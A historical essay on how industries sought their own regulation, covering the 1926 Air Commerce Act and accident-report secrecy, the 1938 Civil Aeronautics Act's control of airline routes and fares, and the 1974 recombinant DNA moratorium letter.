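The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to rate the airworthiness of every registered aircraft. Pilots and mechanics needed certificates and had to pass periodic examinations. The Secretary also had to write traffic rules, including rules on safe altitudes, and publish the causes of accidents. Anyone refused a certificate could demand a public hearing.

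The government could collect the $500 penalty for breaking these rules by seizing the aircraft. Congress reserved prison terms for worse offenses, such as forging a certificate or showing a false navigation light. The Secretary could reduce or cancel a fine, and he could accept inspection reports from qualified employees of an aircraft's manufacturer or owner. Accepting these reports probably helped a small agency get through its work, but it allowed a company's own employee to vouch for its airplane.

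MacCracken became the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch in the Department of Commerce. Under his regulations, commercial pilots had to pass written and flying tests and log a set number of solo hours. Private pilots needed no solo hours at first, though the Branch later required ten. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* says that pilots, owners and mechanics who applied by the deadline could keep working as before until July 1927 while they waited for a decision.

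In return, the industry got services it could hardly have paid for. The young airlines were too small and unstable to maintain the Post Office's airways, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The Act let the Department of Commerce take over those airways and build new ones, with lights, radio aids, maps and emergency landing fields. Airports remained a local responsibility, on the reasoning that they were like ports, which paid for their own docks. The Branch lit its first beacon in Illinois in December 1926 and lit the last gap in the transcontinental route in January 1929. By that June, pilots could follow radio signals from Omaha to New York.

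Because the Act also provided the beacons, an executive could support it without caring much for inspections. It gave the Secretary the duty "to foster air commerce", so the same department had to police the industry and promote it.

### Selling aviation and policing it

Those two duties soon conflicted over accident reports. At first MacCracken published detailed findings, as the Act seemed to require. After pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, the Branch switched to publishing statistics twice a year without explaining individual crashes. Randy Johnson (2000) follows the resulting argument in *The "Rock"*.

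In September 1929 an airliner crashed in New Mexico, and one of the state's senators, Sam Bratton, demanded to know why. The Secretary of Commerce admitted to a Senate committee that he had told the airline the cause. Senator Kenneth McKellar asked why the Secretary had not told the families of the dead. In January 1930, after another crash killed seven people near Kansas City, company employees destroyed the wreckage with the permission of a federal inspector, Richard Lees. "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," Lees explained, and wreckage lying around had "a bad effect".

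The Branch had a serious argument for confidentiality, which was that witnesses might speak more openly if they knew that lawyers could not use their words in court. Senator Hiram Bingham described a crash that had baffled investigators until a friend of the dead pilot told them privately that the two men had been drinking before the flight. The Attorney General also decided that publishing statistics substantially complied with the Act. But the need for candid witnesses did not justify telling an airline the cause of a crash while withholding it from the victims' families. Findings could also be published without being used in lawsuits. Railroad investigators published theirs under a law that kept the findings out of court, and Bingham proposed the same for aviation. He wondered aloud whether some companies were blocking his bill because they feared its effect on business.

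In May 1930 the Senate voted 42 to 23 to demand the causes of all accidents since the Act. The Branch abandoned its policy of secrecy only after the football coach Knute Rockne died in an airliner crash in March 1931 and newspapers across the country wanted an explanation.

This episode suggests that safety rules do not always create confidence. Inspections that prevent crashes help both passengers and airlines, but a report that blames an airline for a crash may help future passengers while driving away its customers for months. An industry that wants regulation to reassure the public therefore has a reason to support inspection and resist disclosure.

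### What changed after 1926

Airlines had fewer accidents per mile flown each year from 1932 to 1934. *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) gives one accident for every 368,185 miles in the first half of 1932. TIME (1935) reported that the figure rose to just over 500,000 miles in 1933 and nearly 700,000 in 1934. However, deaths rose from 16 in 1933 to 31 in 1934 because accidents killed more people on average. With so few fatal crashes, one or two bad ones could change a year's total.

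These figures can't show how much safer the Act made flying, because they start about six years after it passed and the Chamber's count for 1922 gives accidents without the miles flown. A federal license also clearly did not make all flying equally safe. *Aeroplane Accidents in U.S.A.* (1931) reports 104 passenger deaths outside the scheduled airlines in the second half of 1930, or one for every 543,294 miles. The airlines' 1934 figures work out at roughly one passenger death for every 2.4 million miles, though the comparison is rough because the years differ.

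Airline passenger traffic doubled in 1930, according to the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce's *The 1931 Aircraft Year Book* (1931). The Act was one of several possible causes. Mail contracts were probably more important to the airlines' survival, since TIME wrote in 1930 that no passenger line could expect to make money without one. European experience also suggests that money mattered more than rules. British airlines at first received no subsidy, and the two largest suspended their flights when they could not compete with subsidized French lines. The British government began paying subsidies in March 1921.

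Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris in May 1927, just as the first federal licenses were being issued. His flight sent aviation shares up and made flying far more popular, so it is hard to separate his influence from MacCracken's when comparing 1926 with 1928. Lighter, more powerful engines and all-metal designs were also arriving before the Act passed, while the old military airplanes were wearing out. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *All Good Things Must Come to an End* calls the Act the "death-knell" of the stunt flyers, but they would eventually have lost their cheap airplanes even without it.

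The case that the Act itself made a difference is strongest for night flying, because airlines needed lighted routes, though the Post Office had already begun building them. The case that it raised public confidence is weaker. *The Nation* was still asking in 1930 whether it was safe to fly, and *Reader's Digest* said in 1934 that it was not.

### The industry's motives

Aviation executives asked for federal rules in 1921, when Congress had little interest in the subject. The timing suggests they were not giving in to a federal law that was already on its way. They were partly guarding against state rules, which they expected to conflict.

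The cost of the rules would have fallen most heavily on the gypsy pilots. These pilots mostly sold short rides and stunts, and the airlines hardly competed even with each other, so raising rivals' costs seems an unlikely motive for the airlines. The manufacturers are easier to suspect. They were trying to sell new airplanes while old military ones cost a few hundred dollars, so they stood to gain if inspectors grounded the worst of the old ones. McMillan Johnson mentions only the manufacturers' hope that certificates would weed out unsafe designs and reassure the public. The surviving letters do not settle what the firms' motives were, because executives wrote them to Hoover, whose help they wanted, and had little reason to mention a commercial advantage.

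Aircraft and engine production fell by half from 1929 to 1930, and in the autumn of 1930 about 100 manufacturers and operators met Young in Washington to discuss changes to the rules. The manufacturers made five requests. They wanted students to be able to take lessons without a permit or medical examination, and private pilots to have cheaper medical examinations. They also asked the government to resume inspections at their factories, let them make small design changes without constant approval, and drop proposed performance standards, including limits on landing speed.

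The manufacturers were not asking to repeal the Act, and some of these requests may have been reasonable. But a "student" here usually meant someone who might buy an airplane. In 1921 the manufacturers had hoped that federal rules would help them find customers, but by 1930 they thought some of the rules were turning customers away. Young promised to cooperate but told them that the slump had not reduced the need for airworthy aircraft and that every airplane would still have to meet the minimum requirements.

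## Airlines and the control of competition in 1938

Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, anyone with licensed pilots and airworthy aircraft could start an airline. In the late 1930s the established airlines said competition was ruining them and asked Congress to have a federal agency supervise fares and decide who could fly each route. The public had demanded the regulation of railroads, but the airlines themselves "pleaded" for regulation, as Bluestone (1953) notes in *The Problem of Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines*.

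### The airlines after 1934

For most of their short history, the airlines had depended on mail contracts. Baehr (1987), in *America's Airlines*, dates profitable passenger flying to 1936, when the 21-seat Douglas DC-3 arrived. Before that, Postmaster General Walter Folger Brown had used the contracts to build up a few strong companies. At meetings in 1930, later known as the "Spoils Conferences", he awarded the main long-distance routes to the forerunners of TWA, American, United and Eastern, and small companies had almost no chance to bid.

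In 1934 a Senate inquiry led by Hugo Black attacked these awards. President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts and told the Army to fly the mail. Twelve people died as a result in eleven weeks, according to TIME's *Transport*. The airlines got the mail back some months later, but they had to bid against one another for contracts that lasted only a year. A new law also broke up the holding companies that had owned both airlines and aircraft factories.

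An airline bidding for a mail route might bid below cost to get a foothold on a route that could be valuable later. In 1938 Eastern offered to fly one Texas mail route for nothing. Federal authority was also divided. The Post Office awarded the mail routes, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railroads, reviewed what airlines were paid to carry the mail, and the Department of Commerce handled safety. None of them could stop a new company from carrying passengers on a route where an established one was already losing money. By 1937 investors had lost half of the $125 million they had put into airlines.

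Crashes added to the pressure on Congress. In 1935 Senator Bronson Cutting died when a TWA airliner crashed, and the Senate opened an inquiry. According to TIME, Charles Dolan, one of the inquiry's investigators, testified that the government's aviation bureau had economized "to a hazardous extent". He said the airlines spent heavily on safety equipment despite heavy losses, and deserved most of the credit for making air travel five times safer than in 1927.

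### The Air Transport Association's case

In 1936 all the scheduled airlines left the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, because manufacturers dominated it, and formed the Air Transport Association of America. Its president was Colonel Edgar Gorrell, an Army flier. According to TIME, the association's purposes included coordinating the airlines' schedules, credit and advertising. Such coordination between rivals could be risky under competition law, so the airlines had a reason to want a regulator that could approve their agreements.

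At the Senate inquiry, Gorrell asked for about $14 million worth of navigation aids and staff. In 1937 and 1938 he also asked for economic regulation. He told congressional committees that air transport was vulnerable to the same destructive competition as the early railroads, and that irresponsible competition might be a more serious threat than monopoly. He said Congress had to act in the 1938 session because without its immediate help "this industry as we now know it cannot exist".

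An airline might fear a competitor so much because a route that is profitable for one airline can lose money for two. Suppose a flight costs $200 whether its 21 seats are full or empty, and 14 people a day will pay $20 each to take it. A single airline collects $280 and makes $80. If a second airline starts a daily flight and takes half of the passengers, each collects $140 and loses $60. Each is also tempted to cut its fare, because it could fill its 14 empty seats at almost no extra cost. Both then lose even more, unless the lower fares attract many more travelers.

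In most trades, one of the two would eventually give up and the other would go back to making $80, without help from Congress. The case for a rule was stronger in aviation, because taxpayers supported the airlines through the mail and because a company short of money might neglect its airplanes. But Dolan's testimony suggests that the airlines had kept buying safety equipment while they lost money. Their losses also had causes other than competition, including the Depression, the cancelled contracts, and airplanes too small to make a profit from passengers.

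Clarence Lea, the California congressman who sponsored the House bill, worried about the industry's success as much as its failure. *Competition Under the Civil Aeronautics Act* (Highsaw and Burt, 1945) quotes his explanation to the House in May 1938 that the airplane was about to "engage successfully in passenger and express business", which left the field open to cutthroat competition. This fits awkwardly with Gorrell's argument, since an industry on the point of collapse would not attract many newcomers, but both men wanted an agency that could give an airline what Lea called "security of route".

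### Opponents and allies in the government

The Post Office warned in March 1937 that monopolies would probably result if independent operators could not fly without a certificate. The Department of Commerce had already said it was "unalterably opposed" to certificates in so young an industry, which in its view did not yet have enough competition to develop the potential traffic. Both departments had a selfish reason to object, since they stood to lose power under the proposed laws, but critics of the airlines made much the same objections forty years later.

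The bills that the Senate Interstate Commerce Committee (1937) examined that April would have put air transport under the ICC. Pat McCarran of Nevada, who led the effort in the Senate, wanted to keep aviation out of the president's control. The White House preferred an agency within the executive branch, arguing that aviation was too closely tied to national defense to go elsewhere. Later that year Roosevelt set up a committee of the departments concerned, and many people credited his son and secretary, James, with getting them to support a revised version of Lea's bill. The final law created a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, whose five members could be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. As in 1926, the airlines' request succeeded only after a president backed it for his own reasons.

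The law also benefited pilots by requiring every airline to keep their pay and hours in line with a 1934 labor ruling, and to bargain with its employees under the law that covered railroads. The pay rule gave established airlines some protection too, because a new company could not undercut them by paying pilots less. Roosevelt later appointed a vice-president of the pilots' union to the board that investigated accidents, and an executive of Pan American Airways to the Authority, according to TIME.

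### How the Civil Aeronautics Act worked

The Civil Aeronautics Act, which the U.S. Congress (1938) passed that June, relied mainly on the certificate of public convenience and necessity, which an airline needed for each route. To get one, a company had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and that the public needed it. The first requirement resembles a safety license, since any competent company can meet it. Under the second, the Authority could refuse even a safe airline if it thought the existing service was good enough. Anyone with an interest could file a protest, so the airlines already on a route could argue against a newcomer at a public hearing.

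Established airlines had what lawyers call a grandfather right and did not have to show a public need. If an airline had flown a route continuously from 14 May 1938 until the certificate rules took effect, and applied within 120 days of the Act's passage, the Authority had to give it a certificate "upon proof of such fact only", unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. The certificates had no expiry date. The Authority could revoke one only if the airline committed an intentional violation and then failed to obey an order to comply.

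Airlines had to publish their fares, charge exactly those fares, and give thirty days' notice of any change. An airline planning a discount therefore had to tell its competitors a month in advance. The Authority could also reject an unreasonable fare and set another. Mergers and many agreements between airlines needed its approval, but that approval protected the companies from antitrust prosecution. An airline could not drop a certificated route without permission.

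Under the Act, airlines could still compete by adding flights or buying better airplanes, and the Authority could not stop them. Congress asked for competition only "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of air transport.

A separate part of the Act covered safety. The Authority wrote the safety rules and certified pilots and aircraft, an administrator ran the airways, and a separate Air Safety Board investigated accidents. In 1940 Roosevelt reorganized these bodies, and the five-member Authority became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which controlled routes and fares for the next four decades. Congress later gave safety regulation to the agency that is now the FAA.

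### What happened to newcomers

When the Act passed, there were 16 trunk airlines, the main long-distance carriers. By 1976 mergers had reduced them to ten, and the CAB had not admitted any new ones, according to Levine (1976) in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*. The CAB turned down nearly a hundred petitions for new service between 1938 and the mid-1970s, though it did license smaller newcomers to serve minor cities.

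Freight carriers found it particularly hard to get certificates. After the Second World War fourteen companies applied to carry cargo by air, most of them planning to carry only cargo. The big passenger airlines and their association opposed them, although freight brought in only about 3 percent of the airlines' non-mail revenue in 1948. The CAB let the surviving applicants operate temporarily in 1947, but it did not grant any of them a certificate until July 1949, more than three years after they had applied, and some of the companies did not last that long.

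The Civil Aeronautics Board could also refuse new routes to established airlines or keep them waiting for a decision. Continental spent eight years trying to get permission to fly between Denver and San Diego and then sued the board, as Navasarkian recounts in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*.

Yet the airlines did not get the relief from competition that Gorrell had asked for. By Bluestone's figures, the share of passenger traffic on competitive routes rose from 41 percent in September 1940 to 63.5 percent by 1950, because the CAB kept letting existing airlines onto one another's routes. In 1947 Gorrell's successor was again complaining of something close to "cutthroat competition." The airlines had helped to bring this about. The CAB pointed out that in 1943 it had almost 350 applications for new routes, which together would have made the airline network ten times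 as large. Bluestone observed that medium-sized airlines opposed competition when others were entering their territory and favored it when they hoped to expand into another company's.

### Fares and empty seats

Levine describes how the CAB raised the airlines' costs by controlling fares. It set them high enough to keep the less efficient companies in business. The efficient ones could not attract passengers with lower fares, so they offered more flights and more legroom. Their weaker competitors had to do the same, lost money and asked for higher fares. The CAB usually granted these requests, and the cycle began again. In the year to August 1975, the trunk airlines filled only 53 percent of their seats. Levine estimates that they would have filled 39 percent if their airplanes had carried as many seats as they probably would have without regulation.

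Bluestone, a former CAB economist, had drawn the opposite conclusion from empty seats, that there was too much competition. Using traffic figures from September 1948, he found that airplanes flew fuller on busier routes. A route with 800 passengers a day typically filled 65.9 percent of its seats and one with 2,400 filled 74.4 percent, so three airlines splitting the larger route would leave more seats empty than a single airline would. But the airlines he studied could not compete freely on price, so his figures cannot show what would have happened if they had cut fares to fill the empty seats.

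Fares in California and Texas provide a partial test of the Act's effect on prices. The Act covered interstate flights and the mail, so an airline that carried only passengers and stayed inside one state could set up without a federal certificate. Pacific Southwest Airlines did so in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas. In the mid-1970s a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while airlines regulated by the CAB charged about $39 from Chicago to Minneapolis, nearly the same distance. Southwest charged about $23 between Dallas and Houston at busy times and $14 at other times, while CAB-regulated airlines charged about $29 for a similar trip between Las Vegas and Los Angeles.

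Not all of the difference was due to the CAB. The routes inside the two states had heavy traffic, which makes each seat cheaper to fly, and California's weather causes few delays. But those advantages seem too small to explain fares half as high, and the trip from Las Vegas to Los Angeles had good weather too. Fares also fell after Congress lifted the controls. Navasarkian cites estimates that deregulation halved the average ticket price, although larger airplanes and changing fuel prices make it hard to measure how much of the fall deregulation caused.

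### A year without a fatal crash

In the spring of 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Authority printed a letter from Roosevelt congratulating the industry on the year to 26 March, in which no domestic airline had a fatal accident. The airlines had told Congress that order and safety went together, and this record seemed to prove them right.

But the Act had changed the safety rules and the economic rules at the same time, so the record does not show which of them helped. Airlines were also flying better airplanes with better radios. Even a bad year had only a handful of fatal crashes, so a year with none could be partly luck. The run without fatal crashes ended in August 1940, when an airliner crashed in Virginia, killing all 25 people on board.

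The evidence that protected airlines were richer is a little better. The Authority reported that passengers on foreign and territorial routes rose by about 14 percent in 1939, and it partly credited the Act's economic provisions for the industry's bright prospects. But the Authority was praising its own work, and the economy was also recovering that year.

### Capture, or shelter for a young industry

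Levine writes that Congress passed the Act "largely at the behest of the industry" to protect existing airlines from new ones. This is close to Stigler's prediction that an industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The automatic certificates are the strongest evidence for it. If Congress had only wanted to be sure each route could support its airlines, it could have asked the established companies to show a public need, as new applicants had to.

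Defenders of the Act can reply that the government was already paying for much of the industry. Goodrick (1949), in *Air Mail Subsidy of Commercial Aviation*, wrote that without federal services the airlines "could not operate for a single day". Because the government supplied the beacons and subsidized the mail, it had a fair reason not to support two struggling companies on a route with enough passengers for one. The Act also had precedents outside aviation. Highsaw and Burt, both attorneys at the CAB, show that states had been using certificates to shield bus companies and other utilities from competition since well before 1938, and Congress had extended the system to trucks and buses in 1935. Given these precedents, many legislators were already inclined to believe Gorrell.

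Van der Linden (2002), in *Airlines and Air Mail*, argues that effective regulation began long before the Act. In his view, Brown used mail contracts to regulate the airlines much as the CAB did later, favoring a few sound companies and excluding those that could not provide the service the public needed. The companies he favored still led the industry after Roosevelt's cancellation and after 1938. If van der Linden is right, the airlines were asking Congress for a legal and more secure version of the protection they had until 1934. This weakens the claim that they captured the government, because officials had designed the arrangement and had pushed some reluctant companies into mergers. His account does not explain why the protection had to be permanent. The certificates had no end date, although the usual argument for protecting a young industry is that it needs help only until it matures.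 The DC-3 had begun to make passenger flying profitable two years before the Act passed.

### Why the airlines asked

The timing of the request suggests that the airlines were not simply trying to prevent a worse law. No harsher bill was close to passing, and the two departments most concerned wanted less control of competition than the airlines did. But the airlines had reason to fear the government after 1934, when a president had suddenly taken away their main source of income. A certificate that officials could revoke only after a hearing protected the airlines from politicians as well as from rivals.

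The Act placed real burdens on the airlines, including fixed pilots' pay, published fares and routes they could not abandon. A newcomer would have faced the same burdens and also had to prove that the public needed its service. The rules the airlines sought were stricter for outsiders than for themselves, as one would expect of firms that want to burden their rivals. We cannot tell from Gorrell's testimony how much the airlines also worried about safety or bankruptcy, because he was speaking in public to the people whose votes he needed.

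The later fight over deregulation is further evidence of how much the airlines valued the arrangement, though not of what they wanted in 1938. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the CAB in 1975 and concluded that Congress should limit its power over prices and entry. Levine reported the next year that few aviation companies supported even a moderate reform bill and that perhaps none wanted complete deregulation. Lenders had relied on the CAB to rescue weak airlines, and pilots had won high wages that no cheaper competitor could threaten.

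The airlines eventually split over deregulation. The CAB had long given new routes to smaller companies, and United, the largest airline, came out for deregulation before the final vote. Most of the other big airlines resisted for longer. President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the CAB closed at the end of 1984. Congress ended the control of routes and fares but kept the federal rules on pilots, aircraft and air traffic.

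## The 1974 letter that paused recombinant DNA experiments

In 1974, a group of molecular biologists asked everyone, including themselves, to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, and they asked a government agency to write safety guidelines. Like the airlines that wanted a law to keep newcomers out in 1938, they had newcomers to worry about, because a technique that had recently required a specialist laboratory was becoming easy for almost anyone in their field.

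### A tumor virus in a gut bacterium

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts a piece of DNA from one organism and joins it to DNA from another. The DNA it is joined to is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome and copy when they divide. A bacterium that takes in a plasmid with a foreign gene can grow into a colony whose cells all have the gene. Biologists call this cloning the gene, and it gives them enough copies to study.

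Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford first joined DNA from two unrelated sources in 1971, using a series of enzymes to build matching ends on the two pieces. A simpler method appeared the next year, using EcoRI, an enzyme that Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated. EcoRI leaves a short loose strand at each end of the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it will stick together. The National Library of Medicine's *Protein Synthesis, Tumor Viruses, and Recombinant DNA, 1959-1975* explains that this let researchers, at least in theory, splice DNA from any sources.

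Berg worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. *E. coli*, the gut bacterium in which biologists usually copied DNA, trades genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If *E. coli* carrying SV40 genes got into a laboratory worker, the bacteria might multiply, spread to other people and perhaps give them cancer.

Nobody knew how likely this was. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and experts who reviewed the evidence in January 1973 found no sign that their cancer rates had changed. But those people had received the virus itself, not bacteria that could go on copying its genes. Laboratory habits were also poor. Fredrickson (1991), a former NIH director, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs, and that researchers sucked cultures into glass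 tubes by mouth with only a cotton plug for protection. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg tested his staff for antibodies to SV40 and found that the virus had reached all of them. None of them was reported ill.

### From a student's plan to a conference vote

Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined Berg's laboratory in December 1970. She planned to attach SV40 genes to a plasmid and copy them in *E. coli* to study how the genes worked. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was appalled, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg to object.

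Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* proposing that scientists give up part of their right to follow their curiosity "without regard to consequences". According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), Pollack and Sambrook never sent it because they feared that their director, James Watson, would take it as criticism and retaliate. Three years later Watson signed Berg's letter.

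Mertz gave up the experiment. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes her as saying that she did not want to create "a monster that killed a million people". Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and by the end of 1971 had decided to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine says that he had not planned to put it into bacteria deliberately, but *DNA cloning* (Cohen, 2013) points out that Berg and Mertz have both written that they wanted to. In June 1972 Mertz used EcoRI to make SV40 hybrids efficiently. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, she replied that she had destroyed them in a steam sterilizer.

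Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, used antibiotic resistance genes rather than tumor viruses. Their experiment had succeeded by March 1973, and Boyer described the result in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines". They also agreed to publish their request, which appeared in *Science* that September.

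The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee. Meanwhile John Morrow, another of his students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog genes in *E. coli*, which showed that bacteria could copy even an animal's DNA. Other laboratories began asking Cohen for the plasmid he had used. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of these scientists wanted to do the tumor virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

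On 17 April 1974 Berg met six other scientists at MIT, including Watson and the virologist David Baltimore. Berg remembered Norton Zinder saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. The Gordon Conference had asked only for a study and recommendations, but the group decided to call for an immediate pause.

Most of the group were experts on tumor viruses. According to Cohen, they invited him, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness to help with the final recommendations as their discussions widened to include antibiotic resistance. All four worked with the new technique, and they brought the number of signatories to eleven.

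### The four recommendations

The committee announced its recommendations at a press conference on 18 July 1974, and *Science* published the letter on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four recommendations:

1. Scientists throughout the world should voluntarily put off two types of experiment until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading.
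   - Type 1 was the making of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
   - Type 2 was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to self-copying DNA such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.
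2. Scientists should "carefully" weigh any plan to join animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumor viruses.
3. The director of the NIH should immediately consider setting up an advisory committee. It would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules, and write guidelines for researchers to follow.
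4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975 to review progress and discuss how to deal with the hazards.

The third recommendation went beyond a moratorium by calling for NIH guidelines. A pause among colleagues would last only as long as they were willing to observe it, whereas guidelines could still apply after research resumed. The signatories did not mention penalties or ask the NIH to withhold grants, but researchers who depended on those grants would have found the guidelines hard to ignore even before the NIH attached conditions to its funding.

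The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might be delayed or never happen. They also left much research outside the pause. Cohen, for example, had combined penicillin and tetracycline resistance in *E. coli*. Bacteria with both were already common, so the exception for natural combinations would probably have covered his experiment.

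### Why other laboratories complied

A laboratory that ignored the pause could not have gained much, so it had less reason to cheat than the firms in the two-firm example. The pause covered only two types of experiment, and the February 1975 meeting ended it after about seven months. The letter set no end date, but its readers knew they would soon have a chance to argue for lifting the restrictions. In the meantime, they could do other work with the same technique. In late 1974, Hogness used Cohen's plasmid to clone fruit fly genes, work that fell under the second recommendation and so required care but not delay.

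The field was also small, and many of its members had heard about the proposal before they read it. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, found that Daniel Nathans, who had been at the MIT meeting, described the recommendations to a workshop in Belgium in May 1974 and met with general agreement. Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor a week or two later. The signatories therefore had some idea of how their colleagues would react, and those colleagues had time to get used to the proposal.

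Who signed the letter also mattered. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's remark that the names read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". The signatories included the people best placed to break the pause. Cohen supplied the most useful plasmid and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, so a newcomer might have had to ask one of them for materials.

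A laboratory that broke the pause also risked its future funding. The NIH funded American laboratories and a few in Europe, and the Medical Research Council paid for much of the work in Britain. The NIH had no recombinant DNA guidelines to enforce in 1974, but it relied on other scientists to judge grant applications. A biologist who published one of the paused experiments would soon have had to ask a panel of colleagues for money, and some of them might have put off similar work themselves. By contrast, a manufacturer that breaks a voluntary code does not usually need its competitors' approval to stay in business.

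### Did everyone observe it?

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the pause was "universally observed". Berg had organized the pause, and both organized the meeting that followed, so they were well informed but hardly neutral. The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase, and Grace also says that everyone complied, but these later sources may be repeating the organizers' claim rather than confirming it independently.

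No one inspected laboratories in 1974 or kept a list of their experiments. A biologist could have quietly done one of the paused experiments and published it after the pause without saying when they did it. Small preparatory steps would have been even harder to detect.

Even so, the claim is believable. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their members talked to one another constantly. Plenty of scientists resented the pause, and one who was losing time to it had good reason to expose a rival who broke it. The lack of any well-known accusation is therefore some evidence that major violations were rare or absent, though it doesn't rule out minor ones.

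### Suspicion in Europe

Some European scientists suspected that the Americans were protecting their lead. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zurich, said in 1975 that a colleague had accused the Americans of creating a "closed shop". The colleague argued that they had some interesting early results and would probably go on exploring them while a moratorium kept others from taking up the technique.

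The suspicion was reasonable. The signatories had more experience with recombinant DNA than almost anyone else, and the letter allowed several of them to continue cloning animal genes. But the Europeans could clone animal genes too, and the letter's prohibitions also applied to the Americans. Baltimore set aside his own plans to use the technique on polio virus, and Cohen and Boyer's work on antibiotic resistance came close to the limits of Type 1.

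Berg knew that scientists abroad might dismiss the pause as an American project. He visited Britain in September 1974 and then invited Sydney Brenner of Cambridge and Niels Jerne, who chaired the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization, to join the committee planning the international meeting. He told Brenner that non-Americans must help write the meeting's recommendations. Jerne took no active part and eventually resigned, possibly because he disagreed with the whole idea.

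In Britain, an official committee under Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge, began a review the day after the letter appeared in *Science*. Its members were more optimistic than the letter's signatories. By the time they reported in January 1975, Brenner had been telling Berg for months that they expected suitable laboratories and weakened organisms to control the hazards. British scientists had a practical interest in the outcome because Ken Murray's group in Edinburgh had already put mammalian DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. The committee objected more to a long pause than to precautions, and its view gave the scientists who wanted to resume work an argument to take to California.

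### Stanford's patent

While the pause was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's licensing of inventions, had read a newspaper article in the spring of 1974 about using bacteria to make medicines such as insulin. He contacted Cohen, who hesitated but agreed to cooperate and submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June. A month later, Cohen and Boyer appeared among the signatories of Berg's letter. Stanford filed the application in November, naming both men as the inventors.

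Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments with Cohen and Boyer, refused to sign statements giving up any claim to be inventors. Morrow also asked how Stanford could patent work paid for mainly by the NIH. In February 1975 Reimers reported that some of Stanford's biochemists were concerned about how it looked for the university to seek a patent while "advising the scientific community to 'go slow'" with related research. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and he feared that publicity about the application would disrupt the coming discussion of safety. Most scientists in the field did not learn of the application until after the February meeting.

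The patent and related ones eventually had more than 200 licensees and earned Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, over $100 million, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. Readers of the letter in 1974 would surely have wanted to know that two of its signatories might become the legal inventors of the technique it restricted.

But the patent does little to explain the pause. Berg's group decided on the pause in April, before Reimers approached Cohen. Stanford filed in November because US law gave inventors one year after publication to apply, and Cohen and Boyer's first paper had appeared in November 1973. A pause also had no obvious benefit for a patent owner, who would earn more if more people used the technique. Cohen said that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. The evidence against a commercial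 motive is stronger for the original group than for Cohen and Boyer, who joined it later.

### The signatories' motives

The biologists acted before legislators had shown much interest in recombinant DNA, so they were probably not trying to prevent a particular bill. They may still have been concerned about public opinion. An article in *Science* had warned that research could suffer if people began to doubt that scientists were acting responsibly. The signatories could have feared both an accident and the political reaction to one, and either fear would have led them to write the same letter.

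The letter called for a complete stop to recombinant DNA work with animal viruses, which Berg and Baltimore studied, but only for caution with animal genes, which Hogness, Davis, Cohen and Boyer were already cloning. Work with animal genes may have been safer, as the frog genes seemed to be, or the scientists doing it may have argued for gentler treatment. The restrictions on antibiotic resistance experiments are evidence against the second explanation, because they affected a subject that Cohen had studied for years.

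Berg, one of the signatories, spent the following months organizing the international meeting. Watson soon turned against the pause and called himself a "jackass" for signing. Cohen and Boyer, who had also signed, later criticized the process. Berg later opposed laws on recombinant DNA, consistent with his 1974 request for guidelines rather than a statute.

The surviving private evidence is mostly about danger. Pollack and Sambrook's unsent letter is especially useful because they wrote it in 1971, before anyone could make money from the technique, though neither signed the 1974 letter. Much of the rest, including Zinder's remark at MIT, comes from later memories.

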